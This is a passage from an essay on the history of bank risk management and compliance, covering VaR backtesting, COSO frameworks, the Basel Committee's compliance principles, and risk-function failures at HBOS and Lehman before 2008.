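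Later European rules expand the requirement: the unit must be independent of the trading units, report directly to senior management, and design, implement and validate the model (reproduced in Better Regulation, 2019). Since people rarely find fault with their own model, someone else also has to examine it. The American version of the 1996 rule required an independent review at least once a year (OCC, 1996).

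### Checking the model against the results

A bank whose model understated its risk would hold too little capital, so supervisors needed a way to test the model. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) set out a simple test in which the bank compares each day's trading result with the one-day VaR it had calculated beforehand. A day when the loss exceeds the VaR is an exception. An accurate 99% model should produce two or three exceptions in 250 trading days, about a year.

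The number of exceptions puts the model in one of three zones and determines the multiplier. The last column shows the multiplier applied to the same $100 million portfolio.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Capital charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | $22.1 million |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | $25.1 million |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | $28.4 million |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | $29.5 million |

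The Committee used three zones because no single pass mark reliably separates accurate models from inaccurate ones. If it failed every model with five or more exceptions, it would reject 10.8% of accurate models through bad luck. It would also pass 12.8% of models that cover only 97% of days, and 43.9% of those that cover 98%. The difference in coverage matters because, if trading results follow a bell curve, a model that covers 97% of days sets VaR about a fifth too low.

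In the yellow zone, the multiplier normally rises unless the bank can show that its model is sound and that the losses came from, for instance, unusually volatile markets or trades made during the day. In the red zone, the increase is meant to be automatic, since an accurate model would almost never produce ten exceptions. The first possible cause on the Committee's list is that the bank's systems are missing some of its positions, perhaps because an overseas office is reporting them incorrectly. A backtest would still not have exposed Leeson, because he falsified his results as well as his positions.

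The test also assumes that exceptions are independent. When markets change suddenly, a bank can have several in a few weeks for the same reason, as many banks did in 2007 and 2008. The bank has already lost the money by the time the count reaches ten.

The rule gave risk managers a direct effect on how much capital the bank needed, which compliance officers lacked. If the risk control unit could satisfy the supervisor that the bond and currency desks were unrelated, the bank could count their combined VaR as $3.3 million rather than $4.66 million. This made the unit valuable to the traders, but it also gave them a reason to want a model that produced lower numbers. JPMorgan's change of model in 2012 showed that this could do serious damage.

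### Enthusiasts and sceptics

The CRO title spread well beyond trading firms. In an April 2005 survey for the Economist Intelligence Unit's *The evolving role of the CRO* (2005), 45% of respondents said their company had a CRO or an equivalent, and another 24% said it planned to appoint one within two years.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, doubted that better measurement fully explained the rise of the CRO. Power (2005), in *Organizational responses to risk*, treats CROs as a possible new occupation competing for influence with internal auditors, insurance specialists and credit controllers. He calls them "merchants of norms" because they bring ideas of good governance into the company and promote them there. On this view, a company may appoint a CRO partly to signal that it takes risk seriously. This helps explain why companies with little trading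 wanted a CRO, but it is less convincing for a large derivatives dealer, which needed someone to add up its positions whatever that person's title.

A company could also appoint a CRO without deciding how far to trust the models. Anette Mikes, a management scholar, studied two large international banks in depth, interviewed senior risk officers at several others, and later surveyed CROs. In *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes describes two "calculative cultures" among them. Quantitative enthusiasts promoted risk models as tools for making decisions, while quantitative sceptics thought the models useful for a narrower set of risks and relied on experienced staff to judge the rest.

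A sceptical CRO who saw a VaR of zero for the trader who sells crash insurance might ask a veteran of the last crash what could go wrong, while an enthusiast might try to improve the model. Relying on veterans has its own weaknesses, because they can be overconfident or too friendly with the traders, and they find it harder to defend an unpopular opinion than a number. Mikes's research shows that the two cultures existed, but not which one lost less money.

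### Measurers and lawyers

Compliance and risk management thus recruited people with different skills. A compliance officer needed to know the law and produce records that would persuade a prosecutor or a judge. A risk manager needed statistics, a database of prices, and enough knowledge of trading to argue with traders. The risk manager worked mainly to inform the chief executive, who wanted to know how much the bank could lose, and later the supervisor, who wanted to know whether it held enough capital.

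Risk managers and compliance officers also learned to treat failure differently. When losses exceed VaR two or three times a year, a risk manager concludes that the model is working. A compliance officer could not tell the regulator that two or three breaches of the money-laundering rules a year was the expected number. Accepting an expected number of failures is sensible for market losses, because a bank can avoid them all only by not trading, but it is dangerous when the loss comes from fraud or from an event the bank could not survive.

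Risk managers often had the same training as traders, which helped them understand the traders' positions. But they could also hope to become traders themselves, which perhaps made them slower to object. Compliance officers had less to gain from the traders' success but might not understand what the traders were doing.

None of this required banks to keep the two groups apart, and the OCC had said in 1993 that they could share a department. But a head of compliance with legal training would have struggled to supervise people who estimated correlations, and few of those people could have run an anti-bribery programme. The 1996 rule did give the two groups one task in common, because once a bank's capital requirement depended on its model, the risk managers had regulations of their own to follow and someone had to check that they did.

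## The COSO frameworks for internal control and for enterprise risk

Accountants wrote the frameworks that many companies now use for both compliance and risk management, but they originally set out to stop companies from publishing false accounts.

In 1985, after a run of accounting scandals, five American bodies representing accountants, auditors and finance executives sponsored a commission on fraudulent financial reporting, chaired by former SEC commissioner James Treadway. The commission concluded in 1987 that companies had to prevent fraud through the example of their senior managers and internal controls, and could not leave the job to outside auditors. But managers, auditors and legislators meant different things by "internal control", so the commission asked its sponsors to produce common guidance. The sponsors became known as the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway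 Commission, or COSO. One of them is the Institute of Internal Auditors, which later published the Three Lines Model.

### Three objectives and five components

COSO's *Internal Control* (1992) defines internal control as a process that a company's board, managers and staff carry out to give "reasonable assurance" that the company will meet its objectives. The objectives fall into three categories: effective and efficient operations, reliable financial reporting, and compliance with laws and regulations.

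One control can serve operations, reporting and compliance objectives at once. Stopping Nick Leeson from recording his own trades would have protected Barings' money, kept its accounts accurate and made his fraud much harder.

COSO promised only reasonable assurance because people make mistakes, employees can collude to get around controls, and senior managers can override them. Controls also cost money, so a company has to weigh the cost of each against its benefit.

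The framework divides internal control into five components. Suppose a bank's currency desk buys the currency of a country that fixes its exchange rate against the dollar. Interest rates there are 5 percentage points higher than in the United States, so a $50 million holding earns an extra $2.5 million a year. The bank limits the desk's holding to $50 million.

| Component | What it covers | On the currency desk |
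|---|---|---|
| Control environment | Integrity, competence and the attitude of senior managers | The head of trading disciplines a trader who exceeds the limit, even if he made money |
| Risk assessment | What could stop the company from meeting its objectives | Staff work out how a trader could hide a position, perhaps by recording trades late |
| Control activities | Policies and procedures that carry out managers' instructions | Someone outside the desk confirms every trade with the other bank |
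| Information and communication | Getting the right facts to the right people | Managers receive the desk's position every evening, and staff can report concerns to someone above the trader's boss |
| Monitoring | Checking that the other controls work | Internal auditors test a sample of days and report any weakness |

If the auditors test 40 days and find that the position never went above $50 million, they can reasonably conclude that the control works. They have no reason to consider whether $50 million was too much, because under the 1992 framework a company must set its objectives before it can assess the risks to them.

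### How the framework entered law and supervision

Congress had already created a use for the framework. In December 1991, after hundreds of American banks and savings institutions had failed, it required insured banks above a certain size to report each year on their internal controls. The statute, in govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, requires the chief executive and the chief accounting or financial officer to sign an assessment of the bank's controls over financial reporting, and an outside accountant to attest to it. The requirements applied to financial years beginning after 1992.

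The statute doesn't name a framework. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at American banks, gives guidance on the choice in *Appendix A to Part 363—Guidelines and Interpretations*, which accompanies its own rule. The FDIC tells banks to use a suitable, recognised framework and names COSO's as one, though a bank may choose another.

The same law made managers assess whether the bank had complied with certain laws on safety and soundness. Outside accountants also had to test this compliance until Congress repealed the requirement in 1996. The assessment covers only the laws on insider loans and dividend restrictions, so a bank could have a clean report under the 1991 law while breaking the rules on money laundering.

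Fewer banks now have to file the internal control assessment. In January 2026 the FDIC raised the asset threshold from $1 billion to $5 billion, according to Independent Banker's *FDIC approves ICBA-advocated audit threshold adjustments* (2025). The agency described the change as an adjustment for inflation.

The Basel Committee brought a similar structure to bank supervisors in other countries. Its earlier guidance had dealt with controls over particular activities, such as derivatives trading, but its *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998) covers all of a bank's activities, on and off its balance sheet. The Committee arranged the framework's thirteen principles under headings that closely follow COSO's five components, and added a heading on how supervisors should evaluate a bank's controls. It placed the segregation of duties, which Barings had lacked,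 under control activities.

The 1998 paper is still in force. The Committee cites it in the core principle on internal control that took effect in April 2024, which Better Regulation's *Principle 26* (2024) reproduces.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 extended the reporting duty to companies listed in the United States. Congress passed it after accounting frauds at Enron, an energy company, and WorldCom, a telephone company. Managers must assess their company's controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the outside auditor must attest to them. The Act doesn't require COSO's framework either, but by 2004 COSO was describing it as the "broadly accepted standard" for meeting the Act's requirements.

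The 1991 and 2002 laws both focused on financial reporting, which was only one of COSO's three objectives. For the currency desk, an outside auditor would mainly check whether the bank's accounts showed the $50 million correctly.

### Choosing the limit

COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2004) extended the subject to how much risk a company should take. It defines enterprise risk management as a process that people apply in setting strategy and throughout the company to identify events that could affect the company and to keep risk within its risk appetite. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) wrote the framework for COSO.

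In its enterprise risk framework, COSO added strategic objectives as a fourth category, above operations, reporting and compliance. It also expanded the five components of internal control to eight by adding objective setting, event identification and risk response. Setting objectives had been a precondition of internal control, but it became part of the process in enterprise risk management.

On the currency desk, the bank's risk managers would start with events that could hurt it. The most serious is that the foreign government stops defending its fixed exchange rate. While the rate is fixed, its daily volatility is 0.1% and the desk's one-day 99% VaR is only about $117,000. If the government stops defending the rate and the currency falls by 30%, the desk loses $15 million.

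COSO also wanted managers to take a "portfolio view", which means adding up related risks across the company. Suppose another department has made $200 million of dollar loans to companies in the same country. These companies earn local currency, so a 30% fall in that currency would make their debts about 43% more expensive to repay. If the bank then lost 10% of the loans, it would lose another $20 million. The total loss would be $35 million, which is more than the $25 million the board has decided to risk on any one country.

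The framework lists four responses to a risk, and the bank could use any of them:

- avoid it, by closing the position;
- reduce it, by cutting the desk's limit to about $16.7 million, so that a 30% fall would cost the desk $5 million;
- share it, by buying an option that pays $10 million if the currency collapses;
- accept it, by asking the board to raise its appetite to $35 million.

None of this would have come up in the auditors' test of 40 days. Internal control covers whether the desk keeps to its limit, and enterprise risk management also covers whether the limit is right. A bank needs both, since a limit of $16.7 million is useless if a trader can hide a position of $50 million.

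COSO thought enterprise risk management could give a company reasonable assurance of reliable reporting and of compliance, because both are within the company's control. For strategy and operations, it promised only that directors would learn in good time how far the company was meeting its objectives. The bank can report its currency holding correctly, for example, but it can't make a foreign government defend an exchange rate.

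### The 2017 revision

The 2004 framework incorporated the entire internal control framework, so a company could treat enterprise risk management as a larger version of internal control. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) separates the two more clearly, describing the frameworks as distinct publications with different focuses, neither of which replaces the other. COSO had updated the internal control framework in 2013 but kept its core definition and five components.

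The revision replaced the eight components with five new ones, supported by 20 principles. It also changed the definition of enterprise risk management from a process to "the culture, capabilities, and practices" that organisations use to manage risk as they set and carry out strategy. COSO wanted to correct the idea that enterprise risk management was a department or a list of risks. James Lam, the first chief risk officer, served on the advisory council.

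The main change concerned strategy. COSO thought that companies usually chose a strategy and then considered what could go wrong with it. It wanted them also to consider whether the strategy might not fit the company's purpose, or might commit the company to more risk than it wanted. COSO considered these two dangers the most significant causes of lost value, though its summary gives no figures to support this.

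Suppose the bank exists mainly to serve exporters, and the desk needs to hold only $5 million to exchange currency for them. The other $45 million is a bet on the exchange rate, and under the 2017 framework the board should ask why the bank is making it. A risk manager who only compared the possible loss with the $25 million appetite could miss this question.

### Applying risk appetite to compliance

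Risk managers had long used COSO's framework, while compliance officers relied on the American sentencing guidelines. COSO's *Compliance Risk Management* (2020) tries to combine the two. A professional association for compliance officers, the Society of Corporate Compliance and Ethics & Health Care Compliance Association, wrote it. The paper matches each of the framework's 20 principles to features of an effective compliance programme, with 120 features in total.

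Risk appetite was the hardest term to carry over to compliance. JD Supra's *Compliance Perspectives* noted that many compliance officers find it alarming, because an appetite for compliance risk sounds like a willingness to break the law. Under the guidance, a board can't accept a violation it knows about, but it has to accept that some violations may happen, because no company can reduce the chance to zero.

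The bank might record all its currency traders' calls, for example. If listening to every call would cost $20 million a year and listening to the riskiest 5% would cost $1 million, the bank may choose the 5% and accept some chance of missing a crime.

The guidance also shows why a company can't simply merge its compliance risks into one list with all the others. Perhaps two or three of a company's ten most significant compliance risks would rank among its top ten risks overall, but regulators still expect it to manage the rest. The size of a fine can also understate how serious a risk is. For example, a breach of the fire code may bring only a small fine, but it could kill people.

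Risk managers can also create compliance risks by accident. If the bank cuts the currency desk's limit to $16.7 million but leaves its profit target at $2.5 million, the traders have to earn 15% a year on their position instead of 5%, which gives them a stronger reason to hide trades. The guidance recommends consulting compliance staff when managers set business targets, because targets can reward people for breaking rules.

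### Evidence of process or knowledge of risk?

The accounting professor Michael Power thought that frameworks of this kind could give companies false comfort. In his 2009 article *The Risk Management of Nothing*, he argued that enterprise risk management had become too concerned with producing a trail that auditors could check. A company could document its process thoroughly and still not understand its risks. He also criticised the usual idea of risk appetite as too simple, and thought that a framework built around a single company was poorly suited to risks that spread between companies.

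COSO's own texts give this criticism some support. Under the 2004 framework, enterprise risk management is effective if all eight components are present and working and risk is within the company's appetite. The currency desk could pass that test if everyone assumed that the exchange rate would hold. The FDIC's guidelines set an even narrower test for protecting a bank's assets. The outside accountant must determine whether the bank has policies for this, but does not have to attest that they are adequate, which is far harder to check.

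COSO defends enterprise risk management by saying that it is "not a checklist". COSO expects directors to challenge the company's strategy and risk appetite, and its paper for boards described timely information about risk as a goal of the process (COSO, 2009).

A better defence is that people find it hard to challenge a decision if nobody has written down the reasons for it. Suppose the risk managers have to justify the $50 million limit in writing, and their reason is that the exchange rate has held for twelve years. A director who knows nothing about currencies can then ask what the bank would lose if the rate stopped holding. A regular review also gives a junior risk manager a chance to object without seeming disloyal.

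This defence depends on what the bank records. An entry such as "The committee reviewed and approved the limit" may satisfy an auditor, but it gives the director nothing to question. Banks have reason to prefer such brief entries, which take less work and give a shareholder's lawyer less to quote after a loss. Accountants sponsor and write COSO's frameworks, and they also have an interest in frameworks that they can audit.

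Power's criticism is therefore strongest for banks that keep records mainly for their auditors, and weaker for those that record the assumption behind each limit and an estimate of the loss if that assumption is wrong. If the process has ever led a bank to lower a limit on a desk that was still making money, that is a useful sign that the records are not mainly for its auditors.

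## The Basel Committee's compliance paper, 2003 to 2008

By 2003 the Basel Committee had guidance for banks on internal controls, internal audit and operational risk, but none devoted to the compliance function. That October it released a draft for comment, *The compliance function in banks* (2003), which contains eleven principles. The Committee reworked these into ten for the final paper in April 2005, which it still listed as current guidance in September 2025.

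The Committee's accounting task force drafted both texts. The task force led the Committee's work on accounting and auditing, and its chair was Arnold Schilder, a director of the Dutch central bank (Basel Committee, 2003).

In the draft, the task force wrote that compliance risk management had recently "emerged as a distinct risk management discipline". It left this phrase out of the final paper, but in the press release the Committee's chairman, Jaime Caruana, called compliance "a distinct branch of risk management" (Basel Committee, 2005). Bankers could use this wording to argue either for a separate compliance department, since it called compliance "distinct", or for having compliance report to the CRO, since it made compliance part of risk management.

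### From the draft to the final paper

The task force made the final paper more flexible than the draft on how a bank should organise compliance.

| Subject | Draft, October 2003 | Final paper, April 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses that count | Any financial loss | Material financial loss |
| Reporting lines | All compliance staff report to the head of compliance | Staff in a business unit may report to its managers too |
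| Place in the bank | One department, or spread among the business lines | Parts may also sit inside operational risk or a wider risk group |
| Head of compliance | Must be an employee of the bank | No such requirement |
| When the head leaves | The bank tells its supervisor | The bank tells its supervisor and its board, and gives the reasons |

Schilder credited the many comments on the draft for some of the changes, especially the ones that helped smaller banks. The Committee had said it would not post the comments on its website, so it is hard to tell who asked for which change.

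In the editorial *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*, published in a banking regulation journal, Singh (2005) wrote that the main change from the draft to the final paper was to make compliance the whole bank's responsibility. He thought the draft's definition of the compliance function implied that a single department would handle compliance risk. This slightly overstates the contrast, because the Committee had added in the draft that it had no particular structure in mind. But the final paper does make senior managers responsible for managing compliance risk, with the compliance function helping them, so a lending manager is responsible for compliance breaches in his area as well as for bad loans.

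### What counts as compliance risk

The Basel Committee defined compliance risk as the risk that a bank will suffer legal or regulatory sanctions, material financial loss or damage to its reputation because it failed to comply with the rules for its banking activities.

The rules include laws, regulations, codes of conduct and the standards of self-regulatory organisations, which are industry bodies that police their own members. The Committee also mentioned market conventions and the bank's internal code for its staff. The final definition covers only rules on banking activities, so a breach of the fire code at a branch would probably fall outside it. Under the earlier draft, a bank or its supervisor could extend compliance to employment law.

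The definition covers only losses to the bank, so a customer's loss counts only if it leads to a sanction, a cost or bad publicity for the bank. The definition sets no minimum size for a sanction, so the word "material" excludes less than it seems to. If a large bank overcharges 10,000 customers by £2 each, the £20,000 refund is trivial, but a regulator can still punish the bank.

The Committee included codes of conduct and the spirit of the law because, it warned, a bank can lose its reputation without breaking a law. The draft noted that some people called compliance risk "integrity risk" for this reason. The final paper adds a warning about transactions that customers intend to use to avoid reporting requirements or evade tax. For example, a company that wants to hide a loan might sell a bank $100 million of gas and agree to buy it back a year later for $106 million. Each contract might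 be lawful on its own, but together they are a 6% loan that the company's investors see as a sale. Enron had used deals of this kind.

### Three test cases

Suppose a bank sells a retired teacher a £50,000 bond that pays 7% a year for five years, but repays only half her money if share prices fall by 40%. The documents are accurate, and no law in her country requires the bank to ask whether she can afford the loss. Share prices fall by 40%, she loses £25,000 of her savings, and the newspapers report it.

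This damages the bank's reputation, but it is compliance risk only if the bank failed to comply with something. If the bank's own code promises to treat customers fairly, the sale probably broke it. If neither the bank nor the industry has a code that applies, there was no compliance risk, even though the Committee warned about this kind of publicity. A bank can therefore reduce its compliance risk, on paper, by promising its customers less. A compliance officer who cared about the spirit of the law would still object to the sale, but in that case could not name a rule that the sales manager had broken.

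An unwritten convention fits the definition more easily but is harder to enforce. Suppose currency dealers in one city have always treated a price given over the telephone as binding for ten seconds, although no contract or code requires it. A trader at the bank quotes a price, then refuses to trade when the market moves against him five seconds later. This looks like a breach, because the Committee counted market conventions among the sources of compliance rules and didn't say they had to be in writing. The bank's likely loss is other dealers' trust in its quotes. But a compliance officer would have to learn the convention from the traders, who might describe it in whatever way suited them, so the practical answer is to write it into the bank's code.

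The last case is a loss with no breach. A bank buys $1 billion of ten-year government bonds that pay 4% a year. The market rate rises to 5%, and the bonds lose about $77 million in value. If the traders had permission and stayed within their limits, this is market risk, and the compliance function has nothing to investigate.

Now suppose that the desk's limit was $800 million and the bank's code of conduct required staff to respect their limits. The extra $200 million of bonds lost about $15 million, and the bank suffered that part of the loss because someone broke a rule. The risk managers set the limit and probably noticed the breach first, but under the Committee's definition the breach could also be a matter for compliance.

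### The ten principles

The first principle requires the board to oversee compliance risk, approve a compliance policy and assess at least once a year how well the bank is managing the risk. The next three require senior managers to manage the risk, write and enforce the policy, set up a permanent compliance function, and tell the board promptly about any serious failure.

Under Principles 5 to 8, the compliance function should be independent and have enough resources. Its duties include advising managers, training staff, assessing new products, and testing whether people follow the rules. Internal audit should review the function periodically.

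The Committee also asked compliance staff to look for ways to measure compliance risk. It suggested watching for signs such as a rising number of customer complaints or irregular payments. These signs are much cruder measures than VaR. If complaints about a product rise from 20 a month to 60, a compliance officer knows which product to investigate but can't estimate how much the bank might lose.

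Under the last two principles, a bank must obey local law in every country where it does business, and it can outsource particular compliance tasks. The head of compliance must oversee the outsourced tasks, and the directors and senior managers remain responsible for the result.

### How independence works

The Committee divided independence into four elements: formal status, a head of compliance, freedom from conflicts of interest, and access to information and people. Each would matter in an investigation, for example if a compliance officer suspected that a private banker had opened accounts for a foreign minister under a false name.

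She first needs formal status. A document known to all staff must give the compliance function the right to investigate and require everyone else to cooperate. Without it, the private banker could refuse to answer her questions about his clients.

She also needs a head of compliance senior enough to support her. A head who isn't part of senior management must report to a senior manager who doesn't run a business line. The rule about departures also protects the head, because a bank that dismisses the head for pursuing the minister has to explain why to its board and its supervisor.

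The officer should have no conflict of interest, so she shouldn't sell services to rich clients or earn a bonus from the private bank's profits. The Committee preferred compliance staff to do only compliance work, but accepted that this might be impractical in small banks and local subsidiaries.

Finally, she should be able to question any member of staff and open any file on her own initiative, and to bring in outside specialists if she needs them. Normally she would report her findings to senior management. If the executives ignored them, the compliance function could report directly to the board.

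### What the Committee did not separate

The Committee required compliance to be separate from the business and from internal audit, but not from risk management. Dating the split between compliance and risk management to the 2005 paper therefore overstates what the Committee required.

The Basel Committee's final paper was more open than its draft to combining compliance with risk management. The draft doesn't discuss whether compliance could sit with operational risk. Paragraph 8 of the final paper gives banks that option because the two kinds of risk are closely related, and paragraph 34 adds a wider risk management group as another possible place for compliance. Compliance staff in a lending department need a reporting line to the head of compliance, but those in an independent unit such as risk management may not need one, apparently because the Committee trusted risk managers with compliance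 work more than it trusted lenders.

The wording also supports this reading. The Committee twice referred to a bank's "other risk management functions", which implies that compliance was already one of them. In the draft, the Committee described compliance as a core risk management activity in the explanation below the principle on outsourcing. It later moved that description into the principle itself, Principle 10.

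The usual account has some support. The paper gave compliance its own definition of risk, its own head and its own founding document, and a large bank that followed it might well create a separate department. The Committee also preferred staff who do only compliance work. But a bank could meet all ten principles with a head of compliance who reported to the CRO, as long as the CRO ran no business line.

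Schilder (2006) gave a better reason for treating compliance as distinct, although he didn't use it to argue for a separate department. In *Banks and the compliance challenge*, a speech to bankers in Bangkok, he said that holding more capital would not reduce compliance risk, unlike the risks covered by the Committee's new capital rules. Extra capital can keep a bank solvent after a bad year of lending or pay a fine, but it can't restore a licence or make a private banker identify his clients. Compliance officers therefore had little use for the main tool that risk managers had gained in the 1990s, a number that determined how much capital the bank needed.

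### A test at ABN AMRO

Schilder's central bank had just dealt with a case that showed how hard the principles were to apply. In July 2004, American regulators found weaknesses in the anti-money-laundering controls at the New York office of ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank. The office cleared dollar payments for customers around the world. The bank agreed to fix the problems, enlarged and centralised its compliance function, and bought new computer systems.

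While the bank was doing this, its auditors also found that employees at an overseas branch had been removing details from the payment instructions of Libyan and Iranian clients, so that the New York office's filter for American sanctions wouldn't block the payments. European law allowed the bank to deal with these clients, but American sanctions restricted it. In December 2005 the American regulators fined the bank $75 million, and it also agreed to give $5 million to a fund for training bank examiners.

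The case supports the Committee's insistence on a separate audit function, since the auditors caught the branch. It is less encouraging about compliance, because a stronger compliance department in New York could do little about payments that staff abroad had disguised before they arrived. Those staff knew the rules well enough to get around them.

Schilder concluded that banks needed detailed instructions as well as principles, because a bank that operates in many countries has to follow many specific rules. He also suggested including compliance in each employee's annual appraisal, alongside the usual sales targets, but admitted that compliance objectives were hard to measure.

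### Apreda's objections

Rodolfo Apreda directed a centre for governance studies at the University of CEMA in Argentina. In *Compliance risk and the compliance function could enhance corporate governance* (2007), he argued that the Committee had written too many principles, and pointed out that the American founders had needed only seven articles for a constitution. He also thought that the principles overlapped and that the Committee had mixed them with good practices.

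He is right about the overlap, because the Committee introduced Principles 3 and 4 as the most important elements of Principle 2. His complaint about good practices is only partly fair. The Committee put most of them in the guidance below each principle and allowed banks to use other methods that worked, but it put one practice, an annual review by the board, in Principle 1.

Apreda's more serious objection was that the four elements of independence did not identify what makes compliance independent. He thought a head, staff and formal status needed no discussion, because any department has them. In his view, independence depends on whom compliance answers to. He wanted it to report on important matters to the chief executive, with a written right to go directly to the board. He thought placing compliance inside another staff unit, as the Committee allowed, would create "an almost fatal conflict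 of interest".

The four elements are less ordinary than Apreda suggests. A marketing department has a head and a budget, but it can't open a trader's files or hire outsiders to investigate him. The Committee also included a right to bypass the executives and go to the board, which is very close to what Apreda proposed. A single reporting line would also have been hard to apply internationally, because the legal roles of boards and executives differ between countries.

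His point about other staff units is harder to dismiss, but he doesn't explain what the conflict would be, and it surely depends on the unit. A CRO who has already approved a profitable product may not want a compliance officer on his own staff to find fault with it. The conflict is much smaller if the CRO only measures risks and doesn't approve products. Apreda's strongest criticism is that the Committee was imprecise. It required the head of compliance to have a reporting line to a senior manager who didn't run a business line, but that manager could be the CRO, the finance director or the bank's chief lawyer, and each has different reasons to soften bad news.

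### The survey of 2008

The Committee later asked the accounting task force to find out how far countries had applied the principles and to review recent compliance failures. Twenty-one jurisdictions took part. The Committee then had thirteen member countries, so at least eight of the jurisdictions must have come from outside it.

The Basel Committee published *Implementation of the compliance principles* on 26 August 2008. In a "substantial majority" of the jurisdictions surveyed, banks managed compliance as an important risk management control function, and their practices were consistent with the 2005 paper to varying degrees. Many respondents said that the 2005 paper had prompted improvements, even where serious failures had happened since. The Committee concluded that the principles were still relevant and that supervisors had adopted or were adopting them. It offered the results as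 examples for countries still working on their own rules, not as new requirements.

This is reasonable evidence that supervisors had taken up the principles, but weak evidence that the principles worked. The task force had drafted the guidance it was assessing. The survey covered jurisdictions rather than a sample of banks, and the Committee's summary doesn't give the size of the majority, which could have been 14 or 19 of the 21. A better test would have compared the number of breaches at banks that followed the principles closely with the number at banks that didn't. Without that comparison, the failures after 2005 could mean that banks had been slow to adopt the principles, or that adopting them made little difference.

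The paper continued to gain influence anyway. In October the Federal Reserve (2008) told the banks it supervised that its expectations were consistent with the paper's principles. By then Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, had collapsed after heavy losses on property, a danger outside the scope of a survey of compliance functions.

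## Why risk functions failed to restrain banks before 2008

By 2007 most large banks had the independent risk units, limits and daily value-at-risk figures that supervisors had been asking for since 1993, and many also had a CRO. That November, American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* (2007) said that CROs were gaining influence just as the industry seemed to be failing at risk management. Within a year, Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt, the Swiss state had rescued UBS, and the British bank HBOS had agreed to a takeover to avoid collapse.

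The three main explanations are that risk officers saw the danger but lacked the authority to stop it, that they measured the wrong things, and that they encouraged the risks themselves. The remedy depends on which is right. Giving risk officers more power would help if banks had ignored them, but it would achieve little if their figures were wrong, and could make things worse if they favoured the risks.

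### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, one of Britain's largest mortgage lenders. In a 2009 memo to a parliamentary committee, which Kamakura Corporation reprints, he said he had told the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. He compared his job to being ["a man in a rowing boat trying to slow down an oil tanker"](StrategicRisk's *A senior risk officer warned that the bank was moving too fast*). According to Moore, the finance director stopped the minutes from recording his warning properly, and the chief executive, James Crosby, later dismissed him.

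Crosby told a later parliamentary commission that he had not removed Moore for challenging the bank, the Herald reported. He called a review of Moore's claims by the accounting firm KPMG "completely independent", but KPMG was also the bank's auditor. HBOS's former chairman and Crosby's successor as chief executive both rejected Moore's claims too, Property Week reported.

Moore wrote his memo after the bank had failed, and he had sued HBOS over his dismissal, so his account calls for some caution. But even in Crosby's version, a chief executive could remove the person whose job was to challenge him.

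The case is weaker evidence about risk management than it first appears. Moore told Fraser, a journalist, that he held the two posts the regulator required for compliance and money-laundering reporting (control functions 10 and 11). The bank's largest losses came from loans to companies, many of them in property, and Moore didn't set the limits on those loans. He also had the access to the board that reformers later wanted for chief risk officers, and by his own account he used it but the directors didn't slow down.

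### How Lehman treated its limits

Lehman Brothers' managers had a clear measure of how much risk they were taking. *SEC Risk Appetite, Risk Equity Review for CSE* (2005), a presentation the bank prepared for its regulator, defined risk appetite as the revenue Lehman was "prepared to lose" in a year, with 95% confidence, from market, event and counterparty credit risks.

Anton Valukas, the lawyer whom the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate the collapse, describes in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) how Lehman raised the limit on that figure in steps from $2.3 billion to $4 billion between late 2006 and late 2007. Lehman still exceeded the limit in the second half of 2007, and for several months it left one of its largest deals, the purchase of the apartment owner Archstone, out of the calculation.

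This was a deliberate strategy. Lehman's executives thought that the mortgage crisis would stay contained and that they could gain by expanding while competitors retreated. International Business Times' *As crisis grew, Lehman exceeded own risk limits* describes this as a decision to "double down". Lehman's less liquid assets, which are hard to sell quickly, roughly doubled from $86.9 billion at the end of 2006 to $174.6 billion in early 2008, according to the examiner's figures quoted by Financial Training Partners.

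Lehman therefore best supports the view that risk officers lacked authority. Its risk officers calculated that the bank's risk exceeded the limit, and the executives raised the limit. But a board may raise its limits, and Valukas concluded that the business judgment rule protected the executives' decisions on risk, much as it had protected Citigroup's directors.

Lehman also measured its risks poorly. Its regular stress tests left out its property and private equity investments. When staff included them in a test in 2008, the possible loss came to $9.4 billion, including $7.4 billion on the investments previously omitted. Even a CRO with a veto would have needed this estimate a year earlier to act on it in time.

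### The Walker Review

In February 2009, the British government asked David Walker, a former banker and regulator, to review the governance of banks. Walker (2009), in *A review of corporate governance in UK banks and other financial industry entities*, mainly treated the problem as one of authority. He recommended that large banks set up a board risk committee, separate from the audit committee and chaired by a non-executive director. The CRO would report to this committee as well as to an executive, and be independent of the business units. According to MacKnight's (2010) summary, the committee could also scrutinise big transactions and block them if necessary, and a bank could dismiss its CRO only with the board's agreement.

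The rule on dismissal directly addresses Moore's complaint, if it also covers heads of compliance. It would have helped less at Lehman, where the directors supported the growth strategy, because a CRO gains little from being able to appeal to a board that agrees with the chief executive.

The law firm Mayer Brown raised the further objection that giving the CRO and risk committee a prominent role may lead a bank's other directors to regard risk as a specialist's job. Banks could depart from Walker's recommendations if they explained why. Some of the people he consulted still wanted more flexibility on the CRO's status, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Review of Corporate Governance in UK Banks and other Financial Industry Entities* (2009).

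### Why mortgage securities looked safe

The argument about measurement depends on how banks turned risky mortgages into bonds with the highest credit rating, AAA.

Suppose a bank puts $200 million of subprime mortgages into a pool and sells the right to the repayments in slices. The lowest slice bears losses up to 5% of the pool. The next slice, worth $10 million, bears losses between 5% and 10%. Its holders lose nothing if the pool loses 4%, but they lose the full $10 million if it loses 10%.

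Few investors want the second slice, so the bank buys 100 such slices, each from a different pool, and puts them into a new $1 billion pool called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO). It slices this pool too. Junior investors bear the first $300 million of losses, so the top slice of $700 million loses money only if more than 30 of the 100 mortgage slices fail.

Say each mortgage slice has a 10% chance of failing completely. The expected loss on the CDO is $100 million, but the risk to the top slice depends on whether the failures are related:

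- If they are independent, about ten will fail, and the chance of more than 30 failures is below one in 100 million.
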